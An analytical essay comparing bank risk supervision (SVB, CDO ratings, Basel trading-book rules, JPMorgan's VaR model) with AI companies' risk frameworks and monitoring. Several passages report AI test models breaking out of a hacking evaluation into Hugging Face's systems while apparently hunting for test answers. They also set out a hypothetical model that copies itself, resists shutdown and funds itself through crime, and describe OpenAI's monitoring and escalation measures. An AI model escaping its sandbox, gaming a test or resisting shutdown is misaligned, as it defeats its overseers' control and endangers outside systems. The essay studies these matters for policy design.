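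The liquidity coverage ratio is a better argument for thresholds. Under this rule a bank must hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress, so the ratio must be at least 100%. SVB was exempt. On the Federal Reserve's estimates, it would have fallen short at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023. During those twelve months examiners never rated its liquidity below satisfactory, and for the first five the top rating, "strong", still stood. Meeting the rule would not have stopped the run, since the February shortfall was about $14 billion and depositors took out nearly three times that in a day. But SVB would have had to publish its ratio each quarter, and a year of published shortfalls is hard to ignore. (If SVB had faced the rule, it might have managed its money differently and never fallen short.)

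SVB did face another liquidity requirement from July 2022, based on its own stress tests. It failed those tests, and in October its managers changed two assumptions, which reduced the modelled need for cash by about $13 billion. Examiners knew about the change and planned to review it the following year. The main difference between the two rules is that regulators write the assumptions for the liquidity coverage ratio, whereas SVB could rewrite its own. A threshold is much less useful if the firm can change it, and SVB's ability to do so seems to have mattered more than whether the risk had a measured threshold.

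In *Failure of SVB Oversight*, Rosengren and Comati (2026) point out that SVB's share of uninsured deposits had been close to the 99th percentile of regional banks for ten years, and that securities made up 55% of its assets as early as 2012. Supervisors left this alone while it was profitable and acted only when the losses appeared. Rosengren and Comati think that stress tests with sharply higher interest rates would have forced SVB to change. That is plausible, but someone would have had to choose that scenario. A test built around an ordinary recession would probably assume falling rates, which make existing bonds more valuable.

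Critics of the Federal Reserve doubt that it needed more rules. Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that SVB's public regulatory reports were enough to show, without any stress test, that the bank was probably insolvent at market prices by early March 2023. Another witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examinations had come to resemble management consulting and that examiners should concentrate on core financial risks. The 31 open findings partly support that complaint. However, examiners judged SVB's management negatively before any financial rating turned negative. They might have acted on that judgement sooner if they had not let the bank's good financial results offset it.

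Scheduled supervision hours for SVB also fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, and staff felt pressure to gather more evidence before criticising a bank. The Federal Reserve reviewed its own work in under seven weeks and, as its *Preface* (2023) acknowledges, with hindsight. SVB is good evidence that a named category can fail when no consequences are attached to it, but these complications make it weaker evidence that a capital charge would have been enough.

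### OpenAI's five entry tests

OpenAI's entry test for tracked categories has five conditions, which it based partly on a framework from Meta. OpenAI defines them roughly as follows:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could reach OpenAI's harm floor.
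4. **Net new:** without frontier AI, nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale, with that kind of perpetrator or at that cost, using tools from about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the severe harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

This section uses three risks as examples. In the first, a model helps a person with basic scientific training make a known pathogen. In the second, a model copies itself, resists shutdown and pays for its own computers through crime. In the third, the engineers who run a country's power grid hand more and more decisions to AI over fifteen years, and when the AI fails one January, few of them can keep the grid stable without it.

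| Test | Known pathogen | Self-copying model | Dependent power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, though the path is less clear | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes | Partly, in sealed test environments | No, since it depends on the engineers |
| Severe | Yes | Possibly | Yes, in a long winter blackout |
| Net new | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though older software also causes dependence |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Probably irremediable | Depends on when one starts counting |
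| OpenAI's treatment | Tracked | Research | Not listed |

Reasonable people could disagree about every judgement above the last row. The pathogen risk easily qualifies for a measured threshold because OpenAI has tests for five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, and can run them on every new model. OpenAI says its account of how a self-copying model would cause harm is not yet mature enough for a tracked category.

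The power grid fails the second test because no examination of the model could reveal the danger. The same model would be harmless in a country whose engineers practised without it. The fifth test is harder to apply because the blackout is immediate but the loss of skill is gradual, and in any one year the grid company could reverse it by training people. Similarly, SVB's risk built up for more than a decade before a run that took two days. OpenAI's condition is about how quickly the harm arrives, so it can still include risks that accumulate slowly, but it excludes slow harms that never reach a sudden crisis, unless they can no longer be remedied.

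A slow harm is easiest to stop while it is still reversible, but at that stage it fails the fifth test. By the time it passes, a threshold can prevent little of the harm.

### Persuasion is tracked, dropped and brought back

Persuasion was among the risks that OpenAI told the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit it meant to track. That December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave it four levels:

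| Level | What the model's content can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Match typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper |
| High | Match somebody who can change opinion across a whole country |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest |

OpenAI would not release a model that still scored High after safeguards, and it would stop developing one that still scored Critical. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* reports that one of the document's two worked scenarios was a High score for persuasion. In 2024 OpenAI rated its model GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else. A model's overall score was its highest score in any category, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model.

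In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems called for society-wide solutions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal said the overall revision was meant to shift effort towards safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

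OpenAI didn't cite measurability as its reason, and it could hardly have done so, because it had been publishing scores. The severity argument is reasonable for the lower levels but odd for the Critical level, which OpenAI had described as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The problem may be that the severity floor is stated in deaths and dollars. A stolen election might kill nobody and have no agreed dollar value, so it can fall below that floor however much it matters.

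The same revision created the research categories but did not make persuasion one of them. The 2023 persuasion category had also included evaluations of deception and social engineering. The 2025 version places those abilities under two research categories, so they are no longer tracked either.

Five months later, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google had added a threshold for harmful manipulation. In May 2026 OpenAI restored manipulation as a category in the Governance Framework it wrote for regulators. The new definition covers influence operations, election interference and other campaigns that undermine democratic processes. But the framework puts manipulation in an exploratory tier and describes no levels for it. The law led OpenAI to restore the category but not yet the measurement, and OpenAI's 2023 document is still more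 specific about this risk than the 2026 framework.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release has some merit. Laboratory tests can show that a model writes persuasive text, but how far that text sways an election also depends on who distributes it, what voters already believe and what the other side does. This is a good reason not to rely on a pre-release threshold alone, but it doesn't justify monitoring without a stated level at which the company must act.

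### Why nuclear risk lost its threshold

In 2023, OpenAI tracked nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons as one category. In 2025, it kept tracking biological and chemical weapons but moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories. It cited physical obstacles and classified knowledge, reasons the Governance Framework repeats, so nuclear risk mostly failed the measurability test. The severity of nuclear risk was not in doubt, and was why OpenAI prioritized it over radiological risk.

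Since the demotion, OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, and tests whether they do. But these tests don't measure how much a model could help somebody who got past the refusal, which is what a capability threshold is for.

OpenAI's test counts a risk as measurable only if OpenAI itself can measure it. Government scientists with the right clearances could presumably run tests that the company can't, and tell it only whether a model had crossed a threshold. When a risk like this one fails the measurability test, the sensible response is to look for someone else who can measure it.

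### What existing tests cover

Whether a risk can be measured also depends on which tests people have built. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) used a language model to sort nearly 195,000 questions from widely used public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's code of practice. More than half of the relevant questions were about a model's tendency to make things up. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, which are the abilities most relevant to loss of control.

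The study suggests that a company or regulator that chose thresholds from existing tests would have many for factual errors and almost none for loss of control. Banks did much the same with operational risk when they counted card fraud because records of it already existed. The study doesn't show that nobody tests for loss of control, since AI companies run private evaluations and a question-and-answer benchmark is a poor way to find out whether a model can copy itself.

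### The case for requiring a measurement

Thresholds should still be measurable, because without a measurement a company can always argue that its model is just below the threshold, and nobody can prove otherwise. A threshold also commits the company before it knows which model will cross it, when it has less reason to weaken the rule. But thresholds become less effective if there are too many of them, because a company that must halt development for any of thirty loosely defined dangers will soon define them so narrowly that none applies.

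A bad number can also be worse than none, because people stop looking once they have it. SVB's forecast of higher income from rising rates reassured its managers while the value of its bonds fell. (Whether a test measures what it is supposed to is a separate problem.)

These are arguments for requiring a measurement before a risk gets a threshold, not for keeping unmeasured risks off the list. If the Basel Committee had required reliable measurement before it named operational risk, banks would have had much less reason to start collecting the data. OpenAI partly recognises this, since it commits to developing tests for its research categories.

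### A second tier for unmeasured risks

A better design has two tiers. Risks with a usable test go in the first tier and get a threshold and a fixed consequence, and someone other than the firm sets or at least approves the assumptions behind the test. Risks without a usable test go in the second tier, where the supervisor or company has to keep examining them. Interest-rate risk at SVB was in effect in a second tier, and it got part of one examiner's time for two or three weeks. The second tier therefore needs some fixed duties that don't depend on how worried anyone is.

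Each risk needs a minimum amount of staff time, which a good rating can't reduce, and a rough indicator, even if it is too crude to trigger a pause. At SVB, 94% of deposits were uninsured, against 41% at other large banks. That was reason enough for a proper examination, though it did not prove that the bank would fail. When a firm breaches one of its own limits, somebody senior should decide in writing, within a few weeks, whether to reduce the risk or accept it. If the firm changes its assumptions instead, it should report the result under both the old assumptions and the new ones.

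For slow risks, the indicator should compare the present with a fixed starting year. Suppose that grid engineers' ability to run the system by hand declines by 4% a year. No single year looks alarming, but after ten years:

Remaining ability = 0.96¹⁰ = 66%

The engineers have lost a third of their skill at running the grid without the AI. The grid company could measure this loss with an annual drill in which they run part of the system with the AI switched off. The drill tests the engineers because a test of the model would not measure their loss of skill.

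Manipulation could go in the second tier today. A company could count the influence campaigns it detects each quarter. It could also run a yearly trial to measure how much conversations with its newest model change people's opinions and whether the change lasts a month. Its existing restrictions on political campaigning would serve as the interim safeguard. The company would also set a date by which it must either set a threshold or publish its reasons for waiting.

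The date matters because a second tier can easily become a place to leave awkward risks. OpenAI's five research categories have no deadlines, and all five have had the same status since April 2025. One of them, long-range autonomy, was still a research category when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Some research categories do carry duties. Because of the autonomy category, for instance, OpenAI requires a report on a model's safeguards against misalignment once the model reaches a High or Critical threshold in a tracked category. That duty therefore offers little protection against a danger that appears in the second tier first.

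## Drawing the boundaries between categories

Once a risk category is on the list, supervisors have to decide which risks belong in it. If a category includes risks that behave differently, they all get the same treatment. If activities with similar risks fall into different categories, firms will move business to the category with looser rules.

### AAA company debt and AAA mortgage debt

Before 2008, investors and regulators treated AAA debt as safe whether a company had borrowed the money or a dealer had built the security out of mortgages. Dealers pooled thousands of mortgages and sold ranked claims on the pool, called tranches. Losses reached the lowest tranche first and the highest last, so the highest usually earned a AAA rating. Dealers then bought middle-ranking tranches from many pools, put them into a new pool called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and divided that into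 tranches too. The top tranche of the CDO also got a AAA rating, although it was backed entirely by middle-ranking mortgage debt.

Suppose each of those middle-ranking tranches absorbs losses between 3% and 5% of its mortgage pool's value. A CDO holds a hundred of them, and its own top tranche loses money only after the CDO has lost 30% of its value.

| Mortgage losses in every pool | Loss on the whole CDO | Loss on its AAA tranche |
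|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3.6% | 30% | 0% |
| 4.0% | 50% | 29% |
| 5.0% | 100% | 100% |

If house prices fall in only a few cities, most of the hundred tranches are unharmed and the AAA holder loses nothing. If prices fall across the country, losses rise in every pool together, and with an increase from 3.6% to 5% the AAA holder loses everything. A hundred AAA companies in different industries would almost never fail in the same year. The rating estimated how likely each security was to default, but did not measure the risk that the mortgage securities would default together. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

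The standardised approach in Basel II gave a 20% risk weight to AAA company debt and to AAA tranches of every kind. On 100 million of either, a bank needed:

Minimum capital = 20% × 100 million × 8% = 1.6 million

The American rules were more lopsided. They kept the risk weight on company debt at 100% whatever its rating, but from 2002 they gave AAA tranches a weight of 20%.

| Minimum capital on 100 million | American rules from 2002 | Basel II | Basel II as revised in 2009 |
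|---|---|---|---|
| AAA company bond | 8.0 million | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| AAA tranche of a mortgage pool | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| AAA tranche of a CDO | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | 3.2 million |

Under these weights, banks could reduce the capital they needed by repackaging loans. An American bank with 100 million of ordinary home loans, at a 50% weight, needed 4 million of capital. If it turned the loans into tranches, sold the riskiest 10 million and kept 90 million rated AAA, it needed only 1.44 million. The sale did transfer the first losses, but the bank kept nearly all of its exposure to a national collapse in house prices.

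The 2002 change allows a fairly clean test of whether investors responded. Stanton and Wallace (2018), in *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage*, found that yields on AAA and AA bonds backed by commercial mortgages fell relative to company bond yields after the capital rules eased for them, which suggests that buyers wanted them more. Yields on lower-rated bonds, whose capital treatment had not improved, showed no comparable fall.

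Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2014), in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much across Banks?*, estimated that holdings of these tranches exceeded the main measure of capital at some large American banks but were trivial at the typical bank. All of these banks faced the same risk weights, so the weights can't explain the difference. The banks with large holdings tended to be the ones that built such securities themselves. The AAA category probably made the securities cheaper to hold and easier to sell, but large holdings also depended on having a business that produced them.

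In 2009 the Basel Committee split the category and doubled the weight on AAA tranches of securities made from other tranches to 40%, which was sensible but late. The deposit categories at Silicon Valley Bank had a similar fault, since "core" deposits included uninsured business accounts that customers could empty in a day. In both cases supervisors could have asked whether a single plausible event would severely affect part of the category and barely affect the rest. If so, the category needs splitting. But every split adds a boundary, and firms may then choose which side to be on.

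### The trading book and the banking book

The Basel rules divide a bank's assets into a trading book, for assets the bank intends to resell soon, and a banking book, for loans and other assets it intends to keep. The division makes sense because a bank worries about a bond's price if it plans to sell the bond next week, and about whether the borrower will pay if it plans to hold the bond for ten years.

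From 1996, banks could use their own models to set capital for the trading book. In simplified form, a bank estimated the loss that it would exceed in only one ten-day period out of a hundred, and held at least three times that amount. Suppose a AAA tranche worth 100 million had barely moved in price during several calm years, so that the model put this loss at 0.2%:

Banking book = 20% × 100 million × 8% = 1.6 million

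Trading book = 3 × 0.2% × 100 million = 0.6 million

The bank could cut its requirement by more than half by declaring that it meant to trade the tranche. The boundary depended on the bank's intention, which a supervisor would have had trouble disproving. When the Basel Committee revised the market-risk rules in July 2009, it said that the trading book had been an important source of losses and of the build-up of debt in the crisis. That doesn't prove that banks chose the trading book for its lower requirement, since dealers had genuine reasons to hold securities for sale.

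Banks also moved assets the other way when it suited them. In October 2008 the International Accounting Standards Board, under heavy political pressure, let banks reclassify some trading assets as loans, so that they no longer had to report every fall in market price. This boundary was part of the accounting rules rather than the capital rules, but it also depended largely on the bank's intentions. Deutsche Bank used the change to avoid about €845 million of write-downs in a single quarter, for which it reported a small profit.

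The Basel Committee redrew the capital boundary in 2016 and refined it in 2019. The new standard lists the instruments that normally belong in each book. A bank needs its supervisor's approval to move an asset afterwards, and if the move lowers the capital requirement, the bank must hold the difference as a surcharge. In the example above, the surcharge would be 1.0 million and would shrink only as the asset matured. The surcharge is useful because supervisors no longer have to work out why a bank wants to move an asset. A bank with a good reason can still move it, but gets no capital benefit from doing so. The lists are also necessary because the surcharge doesn't apply to the bank's first choice of book.

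### Losses that are both credit and operational

Sometimes one event fits two categories. Suppose a borrower uses forged accounts to get a loan, a loan officer fails to check them, and the borrower defaults. The bank's loss is a credit loss because the borrower didn't pay, and also an operational loss because it involved fraud and a failed control.

The choice affects capital. Take the bank from the earlier example of the operational-risk formula, with average losses of €18 million a year and a requirement of €270 million. The formula uses a ten-year average, so if the bank books the fraud as an operational loss:

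Average annual loss = 18 + (10 ÷ 10) = €19 million

Loss component = 15 × 19 = €285 million

Capital = 270 × ln(e − 1 + (285 ÷ 270)^0.8) = about €274 million

The bank would have to hold roughly €4 million more for ten years. If it books the fraud as a credit loss, this part of its requirement doesn't change. Power's worry that departments would relabel their losses therefore applies to whole banks too.

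Basel II set rules for losses on the border between operational and credit risk. If banks had historically recorded these as credit losses, they continued to count them as credit risk when calculating required capital, so that the same loss did not raise the requirement twice. But they also had to flag the large ones in their operational-risk records. Losses on the border between operational and market risk, such as a rogue trader's, counted as operational.

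The flag matters more than which category the loss is assigned to. It lets the people responsible for controls count forged accounts even though the capital is held under the other category. Without it, a bank whose loan officers kept accepting forgeries would see only a rise in defaults and might blame the economy. The flag still depends on staff recognising that a default involved fraud, which they may prefer not to do if they approved the loan.

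### AI in banks as a model, software and a service

A bank that buys an AI system faces the same problem with three categories instead of two. Banks govern models, software and purchased services separately. Model risk specialists check calculations, technology staff control how software is written and changed, and a third team vets outside suppliers. Michael Hsu argues in a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre that a product such as ChatGPT is all three. It calculates an output from an input, it carries out tasks, and the bank buys it from an outside supplier.

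Hsu's best example is an AI agent told to maximise the return on a portfolio. It researches shares on the web, logs in to a broker's site and trades without further human involvement. A model specialist could test its forecasts, a software team could check that its orders go through correctly, and the supplier team could review the contract. All three could do their jobs well without anyone having decided how much money the agent may lose before a person stops it.

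Hsu describes three ways for a bank to respond:

| Approach | What the bank does | Where it may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shoehorn | Puts AI through one or more existing processes, perhaps with a committee to coordinate them | Each team checks its own part, and risks peculiar to AI may belong to none |
| Integrate | Starts from each use of AI, then adapts and combines the processes that it touches | The bank has to work out a new combination for each kind of use |
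| Separate framework | Writes rules for AI alone, borrowing from all three processes | The bank has to decide what counts as AI |

The right-hand column goes beyond Hsu's essay, although Hsu warns that AI could go through all three existing processes without being properly examined. The separate framework adds a boundary that suppliers can blur by adding a language model to software the bank already uses, even though this option looks the most thorough. Integration has the advantage of starting from what a particular system does. For example, an AI coding tool the bank buys needs software and supplier controls but may fall outside model risk. A document-search system the bank builds may need model and software controls but no supplier review.

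Hsu doesn't choose among the three, and thinks the best approach will vary between banks until better practice emerges. The essay warns of a risk but reports no losses from misclassified AI. Banks have also bought credit-scoring systems for decades, and those too are models, software and services. AI systems differ in that they can act and they take instructions in ordinary language, including malicious instructions hidden in a document. These differences seem large enough to justify the warning, but they don't show that existing processes will fail everywhere.

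Hsu also worries about delay, having concluded that banks lost more by going digital too slowly than they risked by going too fast. A bank that waited for a perfect set of categories before using AI would repeat that mistake. Hsu suggests sorting uses of AI by how much harm they could do, with closer checks on systems that deal directly with customers.

### Released models and internal work

AI companies distinguish between models they release and models they test or use themselves. Google's framework, for instance, requires a judgement on misuse safeguards before external release but not before internal use. The distinction makes sense because far fewer people can misuse an internal model, and researchers have to switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do without them.

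But companies use their newest and most capable models internally first, and never release some of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an unreleased model apparently more powerful than its top Mythos model. It had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Zvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggests that the model may be specialised for internal tasks or too dangerous to release. There is no evidence that Anthropic kept it internal to avoid testing, and the company included it in its August risk assessment. Still, a rule that applies only at release lets a company easily postpone the required work by keeping a model internal. California's SB-53 partly closes this gap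 by requiring large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) said they were apparently looking for the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in released products to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's security team noticed the activity, and Hugging Face separately detected and stopped it.

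OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and internal deployments because these can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Those were the right features to worry about, but the company used the type of work as a stand-in for them. A test of hacking ability can have the same features and also run with safeguards off.

The wider monitoring now covers training and evaluations in which OpenAI's stronger models use tools. Automated detectors pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also requires stronger isolation for work that runs untrusted code.

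The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which helps explain why a company would want to limit it to the riskiest work. The pressure to narrow the coverage will probably return as memories of the incident fade.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began reviewing its own evaluations and found a similar problem. Its models had run without the hacking safeguards of released products, as is normal in such tests, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all the resulting incidents occurred in evaluations built by one outside partner. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office dates the earliest incident to April 2026 and says it went undetected for about three months. The evaluations could be classed as either internal work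 or a supplier's product, which is the overlap that Hsu describes in banks.

### Anthropic's contractors

Another failure at Anthropic involved the outside workers it pays to converse with its models and judge the answers, which helps train the models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 none of these conversations went through the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

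The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging for the contractors' traffic, so none of the usual reviewers saw it. The contractors were exempt from the filters as if they were insiders, but outside vendors had vetted them, not Anthropic. Many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers described in Anthropic's policy.

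Google's reliance on background checks to deal with internal misuse makes sense only if the people who count as internal for the safeguards are the same people who have gone through the checks. At Anthropic they weren't. (Google may well handle its contractors differently.)

Anthropic had earlier planned for a similar situation. According to Anthropic (2026), in October 2024 the company described a non-binding plan to assess outside partners' trustworthiness and purpose before relaxing the usual safeguards, so that the vetting would make up for the missing filter. Nobody seems to have applied the same reasoning to the contractors.

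After discovering the gap, Anthropic had one of its models search everything people had typed on the platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

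This is fairly reassuring about what happened, but less so about the method of assessing risk. Anthropic's earlier *Risk Report* (February 2026) appeared while the gap was open and had not considered the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. The company has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also said that, given the discovery, similar problems it doesn't know about are more likely to exist, and Zvi agrees that this is the main worry. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since outsiders would probably not have found out.

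### How to write a boundary

A category should follow the pathway to harm, the steps by which a danger reaches the people it hurts. "Internal" and "released" describe a company's relationship with a model. A supervisor can't tell from these labels whether the model can reach outside systems, which of its safeguards are off, or who can use it, which were the facts that mattered at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a later account of Astra, OpenAI accepts that a model's own misaligned actions can cause harm during internal development as well as after release. The same approach would have separated mortgage securities from company debt, because a national fall in house prices damages mortgage securities far more.

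Pathways are harder to check than a release date, and a company can define them too narrowly. Anthropic's August report lists eight pathways for sabotage by a misaligned model but leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy work. Zvi objects that most of the damage at OpenAI was incidental to what the models were trying to do, so a definition that requires harmful intent would miss much of it. A boundary that depends on a model's intention also invites arguments like those banks and supervisors had over the trading book. It is safer to define the category by what the model did or could do, and to record the apparent intention separately.

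Where categories overlap, the document should name one person who decides what to do, and everyone else affected should get the record. Basel's treatment of loan fraud, which puts the capital in one category and flags the loss in the other, is a good pattern. For a break-in by a model under test, the head of security might decide whether to stop the run, while the team that studies loss of control receives the full transcript. A committee can coordinate the two, but it shouldn't make the decision, because it may not meet until the following week.

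Each category also needs a list of what it excludes and who is responsible for each excluded item. The Basel definition of operational risk explicitly excluded strategic risk, and nobody at the FSA took responsibility for it. For an AI company, the list should start from an inventory of every place where its models run, including contractors' platforms and outside testers' systems. OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to its testing partners for the riskier evaluations of Astra. This is a start, but requiring the controls as a condition of access would be stronger.

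Exemptions need the most care. Banning them would be impractical because some tests can't work with the safeguards on. A company can instead require each exemption to have a named approver, a purpose, an end date and a substitute protection such as isolation or vetting. It can also keep the logs running when the filters are off, and it should count the traffic that each exemption lets through. Anthropic's internal-use setting let through an average of about 12 million contractor exchanges a month, and anyone who had seen that figure would have asked who was using the setting.

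The Basel surcharge suggests a rule for moving work across a boundary: the stricter treatment stays in force until somebody outside the team approves the change. An entry for a hypothetical AI company might read:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Category | Unauthorised access by one of our models to a system that we don't control |
| Includes | Access during training, testing, internal use or release, with or without a person directing it, and whatever the model was trying to achieve |
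| Owner | Head of security, who can stop any run |
| Also receives the record | The teams for loss of control and for misuse |
| Leaves out | Break-ins by outsiders to our own systems (information security); bad security advice to users (product safety) |
| Exemptions | None from logging; others for up to 30 days, with a named approver and a substitute protection |
| Moving work out of the category | The present safeguards stay until the head of security agrees in writing |

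## Including the risk that the measurements are wrong

A threshold with a sensible boundary and a firm consequence can still fail if the measurement behind it is wrong. Bankers call this model risk. It can undermine any category that depends on measurement, and the people who rely on the measurement often have no other way to notice the error.

### From internal models to SR 11-7

Since 1996, the Basel Committee has let banks measure market risk with models that calculate value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. Suppose a bank calculates what its current portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days, and ranks the results from worst to best. If the 25th-worst result is a loss of $40 million, the bank's one-day VaR at 95% confidence is about $40 million. The bank should expect to lose more than that on one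 trading day in twenty, or roughly once a month. VaR doesn't measure how much more, so one portfolio could lose $50 million on its worst day while another with the same VaR could lose $5 billion.

A bank that reports a low VaR needs less capital, so the Committee required a check called back-testing. The bank counts its exceptions, the days when it lost more than its VaR. The Committee uses 99% confidence, so an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 trading days. If the bank has four or fewer, it multiplies its VaR by 3 to get its basic requirement. If it has more, the multiplier rises in steps to 4.

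Suppose a bank's true VaR is $100 million, but it reports $80 million and has eight exceptions over the following year:

Honest requirement = 3 × 100 = $300 million

Requirement at first = 3 × 80 = $240 million

Requirement after eight exceptions = 3.75 × 80 = $300 million

The penalty cancels the saving only once the exceptions have built up. A bank that is short of capital today may accept a later penalty, although its supervisor can also make it fix the model. Even an accurate model will produce five or more exceptions by chance in about one year in nine, so five exceptions don't prove that a bank has cheated.

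The OCC issued guidance on checking models in May 2000. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* extended that guidance to the whole life of a model. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It defined model risk as the harm that can follow from decisions based on wrong or misused model results. This includes using a sound model for the wrong purpose, such as applying a model built for ordinary mortgages to a new kind of loan.

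SR 11-7 set three requirements. First, developers had to state a model's purpose, justify its theory and data, and test it under both normal and extreme conditions. Second, people who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in its approval had to validate it by checking its logic, monitoring it in use and comparing its forecasts with what happened. Third, senior managers had to set up governance by defining who was responsible for what and giving somebody the authority to restrict a model's use.

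These demands rested on a principle that the guidance calls "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned against relying on a model's users for this, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

The OCC never added model risk to its list of categories, and model risk never had its own capital charge. But it had a definition, banks had specialist staff for it, and examiners asked about it, so in practice it mattered more than strategic risk, which was on the list.

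### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies will repay their debts. One trader took positions so large that others in the market nicknamed him "the London Whale".

In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million, and at the end of the month it switched to a new VaR model. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the effect in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

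| VaR of the Chief Investment Office | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2012 | $132 million | $66 million |
| Average for January to March 2012 | $129 million | $67 million |

The office went from well over its limit to well under it without selling anything. Its traders then kept buying, and the portfolio, measured by the net face value of its contracts, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on it in 2012, including about $400 million on 10 April.

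The new model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new values. It divided by their sum instead. If a rate rose from 1.0% to 1.2%, the two calculations would give:

Intended result = 0.2 ÷ 1.1 = 18%

Actual result = 0.2 ÷ 2.2 = 9%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved every change it processed and made the market look less volatile than it was. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that, by JPMorgan's account, the error lowered the VaR. The bank could not say by how much, and the error may account for only part of the fall from $132 million to $66 million.

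The modeller had never built a VaR model before, and the employee who ran the model reported to the modeller. When staff found an early error, they treated it as a one-off. SR 11-7, by then nine months old, had described spreadsheets as "particularly prone to model risk". JPMorgan also had a separate team for reviewing models, but that team approved this one, and nobody provided effective challenge.

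A correct VaR might not have prevented the loss. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly carried on regardless. OCC examiners also received reports of both the VaR breach and the new model that ended it, but did not follow up. Still, the old model's figure would have kept the office over its limit for the quarter as a whole, which would have been harder to explain away than a breach of a few days in January.

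To address this, SR 11-7 already advised banks that adjust a model to run the old and new versions side by side and compare both with actual outcomes. The same comparison could have helped Silicon Valley Bank ten years later, when its managers resolved a breach of a risk limit by changing their assumptions about deposits.

### Do banks shade their estimates?

The JPMorgan case combines an honest mistake with a strong motive to accept it. Economists have tried to separate the two by looking for situations in which only the motive differs.

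*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, studies the introduction of Basel II in Germany. From 2007, larger banks could set capital for loans according to their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. They moved their loan portfolios to the new system in stages, so for several years a bank's capital depended on its own estimates for only some of its loans.

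Where the estimates counted towards capital, they underpredicted the actual default rate by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a bank reported that 20 of every 1,000 borrowers would default in a year, 25 to 30 actually would. Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often than the others, yet needed less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the extra risk. That is the most damaging result, because an honest forecasting error should have lowered the interest rates too. Banks had some choice about which portfolios to move to their own models first, so this was not a true experiment.

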